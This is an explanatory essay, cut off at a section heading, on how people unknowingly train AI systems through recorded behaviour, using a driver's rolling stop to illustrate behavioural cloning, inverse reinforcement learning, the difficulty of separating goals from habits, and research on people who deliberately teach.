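# Learning from unaware teachers: the risk when people train an AI system without knowing it

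## What it means to teach a machine without knowing it

Many AI systems learn from records of what people do, such as how they drive, what they click, what they type at work and how they answer a chatbot. Most of these people are not trying to teach anything. An *unaware teacher* is a person whose behaviour trains an AI system and who does not know this, or does not know which of their actions are used. People do many things they would not recommend, and a system that learns from their behaviour may learn those things too.

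A driver comes to a stop sign at six in the morning. The street is empty and she is late, so she rolls through at walking pace. Nothing bad happens, but her car's cameras have recorded a competent adult going through a stop sign without stopping, and the company that built the car uses recordings from customers' cars to train a driving system.

The driver is invented, but the arrangement is real. Axios reported in *What Tesla knows about you* (2019) that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told analysts that customers train the company's systems every time they drive. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents safety evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla therefore claims to be selective, and a filter might well discard this clip.

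In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose software let them pass through an all-way stop without stopping, which can raise the risk of a crash, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2022). The recall does not show that the cars learned this habit from their owners, because the "rolling stop" was a function in the software that Tesla could disable with an update. If a network had learned the habit from thousands of clips, there would be no separate function to disable.

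### What a system can take from the clip

The clip is *training data*, a recorded example that engineers use to adjust a system's behaviour. What the system learns from the clip depends on how they use it.

Engineers may treat recorded behaviour as a *demonstration*, which a system copies or infers a goal from, whether or not anybody meant it as an example. The simplest use of demonstrations is *imitation learning*, training a system to do what people did in the same situation. Engineers supply the situation (sign ahead, nobody about) and adjust the system until its output matches what the driver did (slow down, carry on). Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, point out that language models arguably start out the same way, since they are first trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote. They also note that the learner initiates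 imitation and the teacher does not. This is why people can teach without agreeing to it or even noticing.

Engineers can also try to infer the purpose behind the behaviour. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes according to what an agent is trying to achieve. A driver's might add points for arriving soon and subtract many for hitting a cyclist. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Several explanations fit the clip of the rolling stop. The driver may care about time and hardly at all about stop signs, she may care about stop signs but have judged this corner safe, or she may have missed the sign.

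The last use is *implicit feedback*, a reaction such as a click, a pause or a rephrased question that engineers read as approval or disapproval. Suppose that the next morning the car drives itself and comes to a full stop at the same corner, and the driver taps the accelerator to hurry it along. A designer could count that tap as disapproval of full stops. Hillier and colleagues illustrate ordinary feedback with a teacher who sees a pupil add 18 and 17 to get 25 and replies that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Unlike the driver, who only wants to get to work, that teacher knows she is correcting somebody.

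If asked whether cars should roll through stop signs, this driver would probably say no. Her *endorsed behaviour*, what she would on reflection want the system to do, is a full stop. The roll is a *habit*, something she repeats without a fresh decision. She would endorse some of her habits, such as checking the mirror, but not others, and a camera films both in the same way. This gap is an instance of the old philosophical distinction between describing what is and saying what ought to be. *Descriptive versus normative propositions* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates it with a pie, where observing that Alice has 60% and Bob has 40% is different from arguing that anyone should divide a pie unequally. Similarly, a driving record describes what the driver does, which may differ from what she would want the system to do.

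Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made a stronger claim for such records in October 2025. He wrote that robots that learn from records of human behaviour come to hold values "aligned with what humans value", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His example was the small judgment calls of driving, such as whether to steer round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He has a point about these, because nobody could write down a rule for every puddle and most drivers handle puddles sensibly. The stop sign is a harder case for him, because what drivers do there can differ from what they would want a machine to do. Whoever selects the clips has to decide which of the two the machine should learn.

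### Four degrees of awareness

"Without knowing it" can mean several things, and the differences matter because what a person could do about the lesson depends on how much she knows.

1. The person does not know that a device is recording her. Tesla's fleet-learning clips come from cameras that face outwards, so they can also catch the driver of the car in front. She may roll through the sign too, and nobody has asked her anything.

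2. The person knows about the record but not that it trains a system. People who pick out objects in a captcha, the small test that guards a website, know that the site registers their clicks. They think that they are proving they are human. They are also, often unknowingly, helping AI to recognise objects, as Signorelli (2025) observes.

3. The person knows that the record trains a system, but not which acts count or what the system infers from them. A Tesla owner who switches on data sharing may well be in this position. In Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* the company explains that the recordings help its cars to recognise lane lines, street signs and the positions of traffic lights. An owner who reads this will gather that her car is collecting pictures of stop signs. She has less reason to think that what she does at the sign matters.

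4. The person has all of this information: what the device records, that the record trains a system, which acts count and what lesson the system draws. Somebody whom a laboratory hires to demonstrate a task, and briefs properly, comes close.

Only a person at the fourth degree falls outside the definition of an unaware teacher. The scale measures knowledge, not consent, and the game *Pokémon Go* shows the difference. Its players photographed and filmed landmarks and street corners, and the collection now contains 30 billion images. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Niantic Spatial, a company that split off from the game's maker, used players' scans to build a positioning system, and that about 1,000 delivery robots now rely on the company's model. Every scan was opt-in, but the headline in Popular Science was *'Pokémon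 Go' players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images*. Both descriptions can be true, because a player can agree to submit a video of a fountain without knowing that it will help a delivery robot navigate.

The same case also shows that unaware teaching is often harmless. A system trained on a video of a fountain learns where the fountain stands and what it looks like, but very little about the player's character or habits. Problems begin when the data records how people behave.

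### What an unaware teacher cannot do

Someone who doesn't know she is teaching a machine cannot choose what to show it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *doing* a task, which means acting to get it done, from *showing* it, which means acting so that an observer learns it. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner works as efficiently as she can while staying hygienic. When a beginner is watching, the same cook makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat. People adjust their behaviour in this way when experimenters ask them to show a task rather than do it. On this account, good examples rule out wrong interpretations. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both consist of even numbers, but a learner who sees only the first will probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2.

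In the stop sign example, a driver who stops at a busy junction because of the sign looks just like one who stops because of the traffic. The two behave differently only when the junction is empty. A driver who knew she was teaching would therefore take the most care at empty junctions, where ordinary drivers take the least.

A person who doesn't know she is teaching a machine also can't mark which of her actions she endorses. A parent who rolls through a stop sign with a child in the back can say "don't do that when you drive", but a clip of someone driving includes no such remark. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point: making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot looks on is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies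 are, and tell it what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hotplate. On a normal morning she does none of this, because it doesn't help her get her coffee.

She also cannot correct a wrong lesson, because she never finds out what the system learned. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a learner that does not represent everything the expert cares about. They define the *teaching risk*, a measure of how much worse than the best policy a policy could be even though it looks optimal to the learner. Suppose the driver rolled through because she had a clear view down the cross street, and the system cannot represent how far a driver can see. A policy of rolling through may then fit her behaviour perfectly well, and the system may do the same at a corner where a hedge blocks the view. Haug and colleagues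 propose that the expert reduce the risk by updating the learner's picture of the world, but an expert cannot do this if she does not know she has a learner.

The standard theory, classical inverse reinforcement learning, assumes an unaware and idealized teacher. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it, she acts optimally on her own, "as if no robot exists". They prove that such a demonstration is in general not the best way to teach, even when the learner expects it.

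Learning from people who don't know they are teaching also has advantages. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) notes that people may find it easier to perform a complicated robot task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a good teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. Ordinary behaviour is also plentiful and takes no extra effort to produce, whereas a driver who tried to give a lesson at every junction would soon tire of it.

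### Poisoned data, careless labels and leaked pictures

Some other problems with training data look superficially similar. In *data poisoning*, someone plants misleading examples on purpose, for instance by driving through stop signs all day in the hope that self-driving cars will copy it. That person knows the data trains a system and wants it to learn the wrong lesson. Defences against poisoning are mostly designed to find such an adversary, whereas the late driver isn't trying to mislead the system.

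A careless labeller is different again. Suppose a company pays someone to mark the stop signs in ten thousand photographs, and by the afternoon he is clicking without looking. He knows that his clicks train a system and what each one means, so the company can check his work against a colleague's and ask him to redo it. The driver was doing her own task, getting to work, and she did it to her own satisfaction without failing to follow any instruction.

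People most often confuse this problem with privacy harm, since both start with a camera. A group of Tesla employees shared and discussed sensitive images from customers' cars, according to a Reuters investigation that Axios mentions in *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* (2023). This would have wronged the customers just as much if no system had learned from the images. Conversely, Tesla states in its privacy notice that fleet-learning clips last at most 30 seconds and carry no link to the driver or the car. This protects the driver's privacy quite well, but the system can still learn from her rolling stop. If anything, it makes the problem slightly worse, because a company that cannot tell whose clip it has cannot ask her whether she meant it.

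### Two sources of the idea

The definition most biologists use to separate teaching from merely being watched comes from Caro and Hauser (1992), *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*. An animal teaches if it "modifies its behaviour only in the presence of a naïve observer", if doing so puts it at a disadvantage or at least brings it no immediate benefit, and if the observer as a result learns something sooner or better than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned. The teacher need not intend anything or have any idea what is in the pupil's mind.

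*Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reviews the cases that meet this standard. Adult meerkats normally eat prey on the spot, but for young pups they kill or disable it first, often removing a scorpion's sting, and they hand over more of it intact as the pups grow. In one species of ant, a forager leading a nest-mate to food waits for the follower to tap it with its antennae before running on, so the trip takes four times as long as it would alone. When animals learn from others that make no such adjustment, researchers call what they pick up "inadvertent" social information.

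By this definition the driver is not a teacher. She does nothing differently because a learner is present, and she gives up nothing for its sake. "Unaware teacher" describes her role in somebody else's training process, and the phrase is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that she is taking care. But the meerkats are not aware of much either. When researchers played the begging calls of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle. Natural selection had tied the adults' behaviour to the calls, and normally that is enough to get the pups suitable prey. Something has to fit the lesson to the learner, but it need not be the teacher's understanding. A company might likewise make the driver's data suit the system it is training by selecting its clips well.

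Two critics find the definition too restrictive, and Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) answer them in *Teaching can teach us a lot*. Hoppitt and colleagues endorse the definition with a caveat about what the teacher gives up. Parents who feed their young give something up and pass on tastes in food, but feeding may have evolved simply to keep the young alive. Such a parent is about the closest case to the driver in the animal literature, since the lesson is a by-product of doing something else.

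Hoppitt and colleagues also give an example that may be the best objection to this worry. Weavers in Iranian tribal communities pass on rug patterns in near silence, mostly by inadvertent demonstration and occasionally by stepping in. People evidently learn difficult things from others who are barely teaching. But the apprentice sits beside the weaver and can look up, and the weaver sometimes steps in, which the driver has no way to do.

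The other source is a popular book, *Raising AI* (MIT Press, 2025), by De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation on the web. De Kai argues that ordinary people are already bringing up the AI systems around them. The preface says that we are role models for AIs that mimic and amplify our behaviour, and that "we need to understand that we are the training data and act accordingly". The publisher describes the AIs of YouTube, Reddit and Instagram as watching all day and learning to imitate their users. "Imitate" is a loose word for some of this, because a feed that records what a user likes and shows more of it works mostly from implicit feedback and need not copy anything the user does.

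De Kai's remedy is awareness. The reviewer in Mindplex's *We are the training data* followed this advice and resolved to stop pressing "like" on impulse, since the systems would amplify that taste for everyone else. A more critical review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, objects that De Kai misidentifies AI's parents. It argues that the engineers who train a system are its early parents, because they shape its basic values, and that the scientists who design the algorithms are closer to evolution.

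The objection seems right about power, since engineers, not the driver, decide whether the clip of the rolling stop stays in the training set. It also exposes a limit in De Kai's advice. The Mindplex reviewer now knows that clicks train something, but has reached only the third degree of awareness and still has to guess which clicks count and what the system learns from them.

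## How a learner turns behaviour into a goal

A car that learns by copying a driver reproduces her habits along with her skills. It could in principle leave the habits out by inferring her goal instead, but it would then have to assume how often people act out of habit, and a recording of her driving does not provide that information.

### Copying what people usually do

The plainest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. Engineers start with a *policy*, written π, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If π(roll | empty junction) = 0.3, the car rolls through 30% of empty junctions. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Engineers write this as a loss, a number that training pushes down:

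loss(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the person did in it, and the sum runs over every recorded pair. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to zero, so an action adds almost nothing to the loss if the policy gave it a high probability, and a lot if the policy gave it a low one.

In an invented example, the recordings contain ten approaches to an empty junction, and the driver rolls in nine of them. A policy that rolls half the time has a loss of 6.9, using natural logarithms. A policy that rolls 99% of the time has a lower loss of 4.7, nearly all of it from the one full stop, to which it gave a probability of only 1%. The loss is lowest, at about 3.3, for a policy that rolls exactly 90% of the time.

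The same thing happens with any numbers. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the best policy for a learner that keeps a separate tally for each situation, which is to take each action as often as it appears in the recordings of that situation. In a situation that nobody recorded, such a learner gives every action the same probability, so it would stop half the time and roll half the time. A neural network would extrapolate from junctions that look similar, which may or may not lead it to the right action.

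Collecting more recordings doesn't change the learner's goal. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses this loss and shows that the learned policy converges on the demonstrator's distribution of behaviour, even if the demonstrator acts partly at random, provided the policy is flexible enough to represent it. A million clips therefore give a more exact copy of how people drive, but the loss doesn't measure whether those people would endorse their driving.

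The car's behaviour on the road depends on how engineers use the finished policy. If the car samples its actions, picking each one with the probability the policy gives it, it rolls 90% of the time. If it always takes the most likely action, it rolls every time, and it would do so even if only slightly more than half of the stops in the recordings had been rolls.

The loss also doesn't depend on which drivers rolled through. Ten clips might come from one driver who stops one time in ten, or from nine drivers who never stop and a tenth who always does. Unless the recorded situation includes the driver's identity, both sets of clips produce the same policy, with a 10% chance of stopping.

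Copying many people has the advantage of filtering out rare mistakes. If one driver in fifty misses the stop sign and goes through at full speed, a car that always takes the most likely action will never do so. But copying won't filter out rolling stops, because most drivers in this example make them.

### Working back to a goal

Engineers have good reasons to want a system to learn the goal behind a person's behaviour and not just copy the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in a 2000 paper. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their observation that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say engineers prefer a reward function when a system has to outperform people, work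 in new surroundings or be interpretable. For example, the goal "save time, and never hit a cyclist" would apply to a lorry as well as a car, unlike a record of one driver's pedal movements.

To infer a goal from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. The usual one is the *Boltzmann* model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the version that Ho and colleagues use, the probability that somebody takes action a in situation s is:

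P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

R is a candidate reward function, a guess at what the person wants. Q(s, a) is the total reward under R that she can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The function exp makes these totals positive and stretches the differences between them. The denominator sums over every action a′ open to her, so the probabilities add up to 1. λ measures how erratic she is. With λ close to zero she always takes the best action, and with a very large λ she chooses at random.

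With λ set to 1, a driver who values rolling 2.2 points more than stopping rolls 90% of the time. A driver who values it 1.4 points less than stopping still rolls 20% of the time. In the model, those rolls are slips, which become rarer the more points the driver loses by rolling.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where they use a parameter β in place of 1/λ. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond that (the maximum-entropy distribution). This seems a fair way to treat slips about which nothing is known, but it is a poor way to treat a habit, because a habit pushes in the same direction each time.

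The learner then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(R | j) = P(j | R) × P(R) / Σ P(j | R′) × P(R′)

Here j is the recorded trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions. P(j | R) is the probability that somebody who wants R would produce that trajectory, and the learner calculates it by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of the separate actions. P(R) is the learner's belief in R before seeing anything, which Ho and colleagues set equal for every candidate. The denominator sums over all candidates R′. P(R | j) is how strongly the learner should now believe that R is what she wants. Ho and colleagues later build their model of deliberate teaching on this one.

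Implicit feedback fits the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to something the robot might do. In their example, a person switches a robot off when she could have left it running, so she presumably prefers it standing still to carrying on with what it was about to do. The driver's tap on the accelerator is a choice in the same sense, since she could have left the car alone.

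But the learner has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. The driver from the first morning may have missed the sign. If so, she never chose between stopping and rolling, and a learner that assumes she did will wrongly infer that she didn't care about stopping.

### Three rolls and a habit

An invented example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on its model of the person. Suppose a driver either cares about making full stops or cares only about time. She rolls through an empty junction with probability 0.2 if she cares about stops, and 0.9 if she cares only about time. The learner starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, then watches her roll through three times.

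A driver who cares about stops has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, probability of rolling through the stop sign three times in a row. For a driver who cares only about time, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. Bayes' rule gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.729), so after three ordinary mornings the learner's estimate of the probability that she cares about stops has fallen from 50% to about 1%.

Now suppose that on 80% of her approaches she is thinking about her first meeting and acts out of habit, rolling 90% of the time whatever her goal. On the other 20% she decides as before. A driver who cares about stops then rolls with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and one who cares only about time still rolls with probability 0.9. The probability of three rolls is now about 0.44 for the first driver and 0.73 for the second, so the learner's belief that she cares about stops falls only to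 about 38%.

The clips are the same in both calculations. Only the assumed share of habit differs, and the conclusion moves with it:

| Approaches driven by habit | Belief that stops matter after three rolls |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the learner knew that the share was exactly 80%, it could eventually work out from more clips what the driver cares about, because a driver who cares about stops would roll 76% of the time in the long run and a driver who cares only about time would roll 90% of the time. But the learner cannot infer the share from the behaviour. A driver who cares about stops but always acts out of habit also rolls 90% of the time, so the learner cannot distinguish that driver from one who cares only about time, however many clips it sees.

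More data can even do harm if the model is wrong. Suppose a driver cares about stops but acts 80% out of habit, and the learner assumes no habit at all. Over a hundred approaches, she rolls about 76 times and stops about 24 times. The learner compares its two candidates and puts the odds at roughly 10²⁸ to 1 that only time matters to her. A more flexible learner that could fit any strength of preference would be less extreme, but it would still conclude that rolling is worth about 1.2 points more to her than stopping, when it is actually worth 1.4 points less.

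Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that a learner infers the wrong goal when it treats a person's repeated poor choices as random slips.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a cleverer learner cannot, in general, estimate the habit share along with the goal. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes every bias, lapse and habit. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

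Their learner already predicts the driver perfectly in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. It still cannot choose between some absurd accounts of her that all fit every clip. She may want nothing and just do what she does. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does in each situation, rolls included. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational and hate everything she does.

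Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists generally do, doesn't help a learner rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the driver has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn a description of that behaviour into one of the absurd accounts. The absurd accounts are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

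A sensible account of the driver has to contain more, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts and when. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment, the irrelevant number was the last digits of each person's social security number. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the driver would have to specify how strongly habit affects her at each junction and hour.

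Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. We can reverse a sensible account of the driver so that she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible to get it. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program that describes her is barely longer.

Parts of the argument are weaker. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. They also only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, partly on the grounds that people disagree about what counts as rational. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove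 it. The basic theorem, that behaviour alone fits any goal, does not depend on the conjecture or the choice of programming language.

A learner that pursues the wrong goal can also do badly on the right one. Borrowing a result from Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as *regret*, the gap between the best available outcome and the one achieved. If nothing is known about the planner, for any policy the learner adopts there is some possible goal on which its regret is at least half the worst that any policy could incur.

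Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguities disappear if a learner can watch an ideal agent in enough different environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) is one example of how the field handles such limits. It assumes players who are at least approximately optimal, shows that recovering the exact reward can still be impossible, and aims for a reward that approximately preserves the players' behaviour. This aim is sensible for predicting people or playing against them, but in the driver's case it would preserve the roll along with the rest of her behaviour.

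People do infer each other's goals all the time. A passenger who hears the driver swear just after a junction will conclude that the driver missed the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that people can do so because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what a mistake looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that nobody can learn them from observation alone, which is a mathematical version of the gap between "is" and "ought". They hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data, and some later methods try to supply them.

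They also suggest examining how the person reached a decision. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and the call fits both goals. If she decided by working out the odds from the cards, she wanted the money. If she decided by reading Bob's confident manner and concluding that he would win, she wanted to flatter him. An observer could infer her goal from these mental steps, but only by knowing what each step meant. A dashboard recording provides far less information than this.

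Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he thinks it is far from solved.

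Christiano argues that a system that only has to match an expert can imitate her, so a more accurate model of her is a better one. To do better than she does, the system has to leave out her mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate model of her doesn't separate these from her good decisions, because it predicts both equally well. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He considers existing error models, which mostly add random noise to good choices, far too simple, and doubts that writing down a proper one would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

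Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. This seems correct for most of driving. A driver who wants to reach the office and takes one wrong turn in a hundred is well described as a rational agent with some noise. But the rolling stop is also part of driving, and it is not noise, so a simple error model can do well on nearly every mile of a journey and still get the stop signs wrong.

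Models of demonstrator error have since become more detailed. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, describes a line of research that treats the demonstrator as a planner with limited abilities. Its own method allows for such limits in how the demonstrator orders the steps of a task and in how she moves. This helps when demonstrations are clumsy or short-sighted. But a driver who rolls through a stop sign is neither clumsy nor bad at planning, so the method would need some other basis for counting the roll as a mistake.

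### What behaviour gives away anyway

Unaware behaviour can still be useful evidence. The theorem rules out inferring what people want without any assumptions about how they plan, but fairly modest assumptions can let a learner infer a lot. Jeon and colleagues write that people "leak" information about what they want. If shoes are lined up by the front door, somebody took the trouble to put them there, and a household robot can learn from this that it should not scatter them.

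Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door in a room with a vase in the middle, but forgets to tell it not to break the vase. Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, it would quite likely be broken by now.

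The algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, infers Alice's reward function from a single snapshot of the room, without observing any of her actions. For a candidate reward function, it uses the Boltzmann model to calculate how probable each sequence of actions that could have brought the room to its present state would be if Alice had that reward. The sum of these probabilities is the probability of the snapshot under that reward. The algorithm then adjusts the reward to make the snapshot as probable as possible, and the robot acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and its explicit instruction.

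Shah and colleagues tested this method in small *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of squares. They compared it with a robot that follows its instruction literally, one that avoids any change to the room, and one that avoids actions that make other states of the room harder to reach. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

| Gridworld | Literal instruction | Avoid change | Keep options open | Infer from snapshot |
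|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train in the way | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to pick, no instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs a battery, instruction covers it | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Train needs a battery, instruction omits it | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

In the toy train room, the robot that avoided change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple room, the algorithm received no instruction. It inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and it went on picking them.

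The failure in the last row is the most relevant to unaware teachers. This vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave it almost no weight, and the robot walked through it. A person who knew she was teaching could have pointed to the vase. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the algorithm had to allow for histories in which she might have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

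The algorithm also needs a figure for how long Alice has been at work. If the figure is too short, her few actions could have served many goals, so it learns little. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence that somebody cares about it. But it underestimates how much Alice wanted the things she was working towards. For example, if she picked two apples and the algorithm assumes she had a hundred steps to do it, it infers that she didn't want apples very much.

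These were proofs of concept that relied on hand-written features and complete knowledge of how each room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with moving joints. These robots have too many possible histories to list, so the newer version learns to simulate backwards in time from the snapshot. It learned from one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg to make the cheetah balance in a similar way, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

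On ordinary running, given a single snapshot of a cheetah running forwards, the method earned about a third as much reward as a system trained directly on the true goal. With ten snapshots, it earned about half as much. A much cruder method, which only rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshot, did better with a single snapshot but failed badly at balancing a pole.

Both papers simulated the people who left the evidence. Alice, in the gridworlds, is assumed to choose her actions by a Boltzmann rule, and the snapshots of cheetahs came from trained policies. The experiments show that a snapshot can contain a good deal of information about a goal if somebody competent was pursuing it. They do not test what happens when the snapshot also reflects habits that the person would disown. Lindner and colleagues raise this problem with the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so nobody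 can tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

They also say that whatever a person put effort into is probably something the system should do too. Bob's mess took no effort, whereas the row of shoes did. Similarly, a full stop at an empty junction takes the driver a few seconds longer than a roll. In the invented example with 80% habit, each roll shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.2 towards "only time matters", while one full stop shifts them by a factor of 2.4 the other way, cancelling out about five rolls. Behavioural cloning counts that stop as one clip among many, and it has no effect on a car that always takes the most likely action.

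## How people behave when they know they are teaching

A clip of a driver at an empty junction fits several goals, and a machine learning only from the clip cannot tell which one the driver has. If she knew a machine would learn from the clip, she could drive in a way that fits only one of those goals. Researchers have tested whether people do this when they know they are teaching, and found that people's choices change in other ways too.

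### Picking the example that rules out the others

A learner that combines the Boltzmann model with Bayes' rule arrives at P(R | j), its belief that somebody who produced the trajectory j wants R. Ho and colleagues model a teacher as somebody who works out this belief in advance and picks the trajectory that will raise it. The probability that she shows trajectory j in order to teach R is:

P_show(j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α

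The sum runs over every trajectory j′ she could choose. The exponent α measures how hard she tries to be clear. When α is 0, she is equally likely to pick any trajectory. When α is 1, she picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the belief it would produce in the learner. When α is very large, she almost always picks the trajectory that would convince the learner most.

Suppose, as before, that a driver who cares about stop signs stops at 80% of empty junctions, and a driver who cares only about time stops at 10%. At busy junctions, traffic makes almost everybody stop, say 99% of the first kind and 97% of the second. If a learner starts by treating the two kinds of driver as equally likely, it will assign an 89% probability to the driver caring about stop signs after seeing her stop at an empty junction, but only 51% after seeing her stop at a busy one. If she could choose which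 of these two clips to send in, she would choose the empty junction 64% of the time if her α were 1, and more than 99% of the time if it were 10. An unaware driver doesn't choose, so the learner gets whichever junctions are on her route.

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people behave as the formula predicts. Each had 60 recruits from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and were told which one held a reward. Half earned a bonus for reaching it. The other half earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but did not know where the reward was.

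Every route revealed the goal once the player reached it, but some made it clear sooner. For one of the goals, a player who moved right and then up was also heading towards another goal at first, whereas going up first soon ruled that other goal out. Participants who were showing where the goal was took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

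This difference is real, but people were far from perfect teachers. Even when a partner's success depended on them, they took the less clear route on more than a third of the trials. People who weren't teaching took the clearer route about a third of the time anyway. The model also wrongly predicted no difference for the third goal. Participants who were showing swerved on their way to it more often, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it at the end.

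The second experiment is closer to the stop sign problem, because participants had to teach a rule that would apply elsewhere. White tiles on the grid were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or lose the player points. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes to the finish. Those showing it knew that somebody else would watch them and then play on a different grid, so they took detours to walk on safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task.

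Both groups won about the same number of points, so nobody could have told from the scores which group had taught better. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which is designed to learn from somebody doing a task. The rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones when it learned from people who were showing. The researchers plot the size of this gain but do not give a number. The result suggests that better examples can help even a learner that does not take teaching into account.

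A player who takes an efficient route and never needs to cross a purple tile doesn't show whether purple is dangerous. The distant vase in the household-robot experiment was uninformative for the same reason. A player who is teaching will take a detour to show this.

However, the detours are useful only to a system that infers goals. A system trained by behavioural cloning would copy them and walk back and forth between coloured tiles for no reason. If a driver circled the block to demonstrate coming to a full stop four times, an inverse reinforcement learner might infer that stopping matters to her, but a cloned policy would learn to circle the block.

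### How much a clear teacher helps a machine

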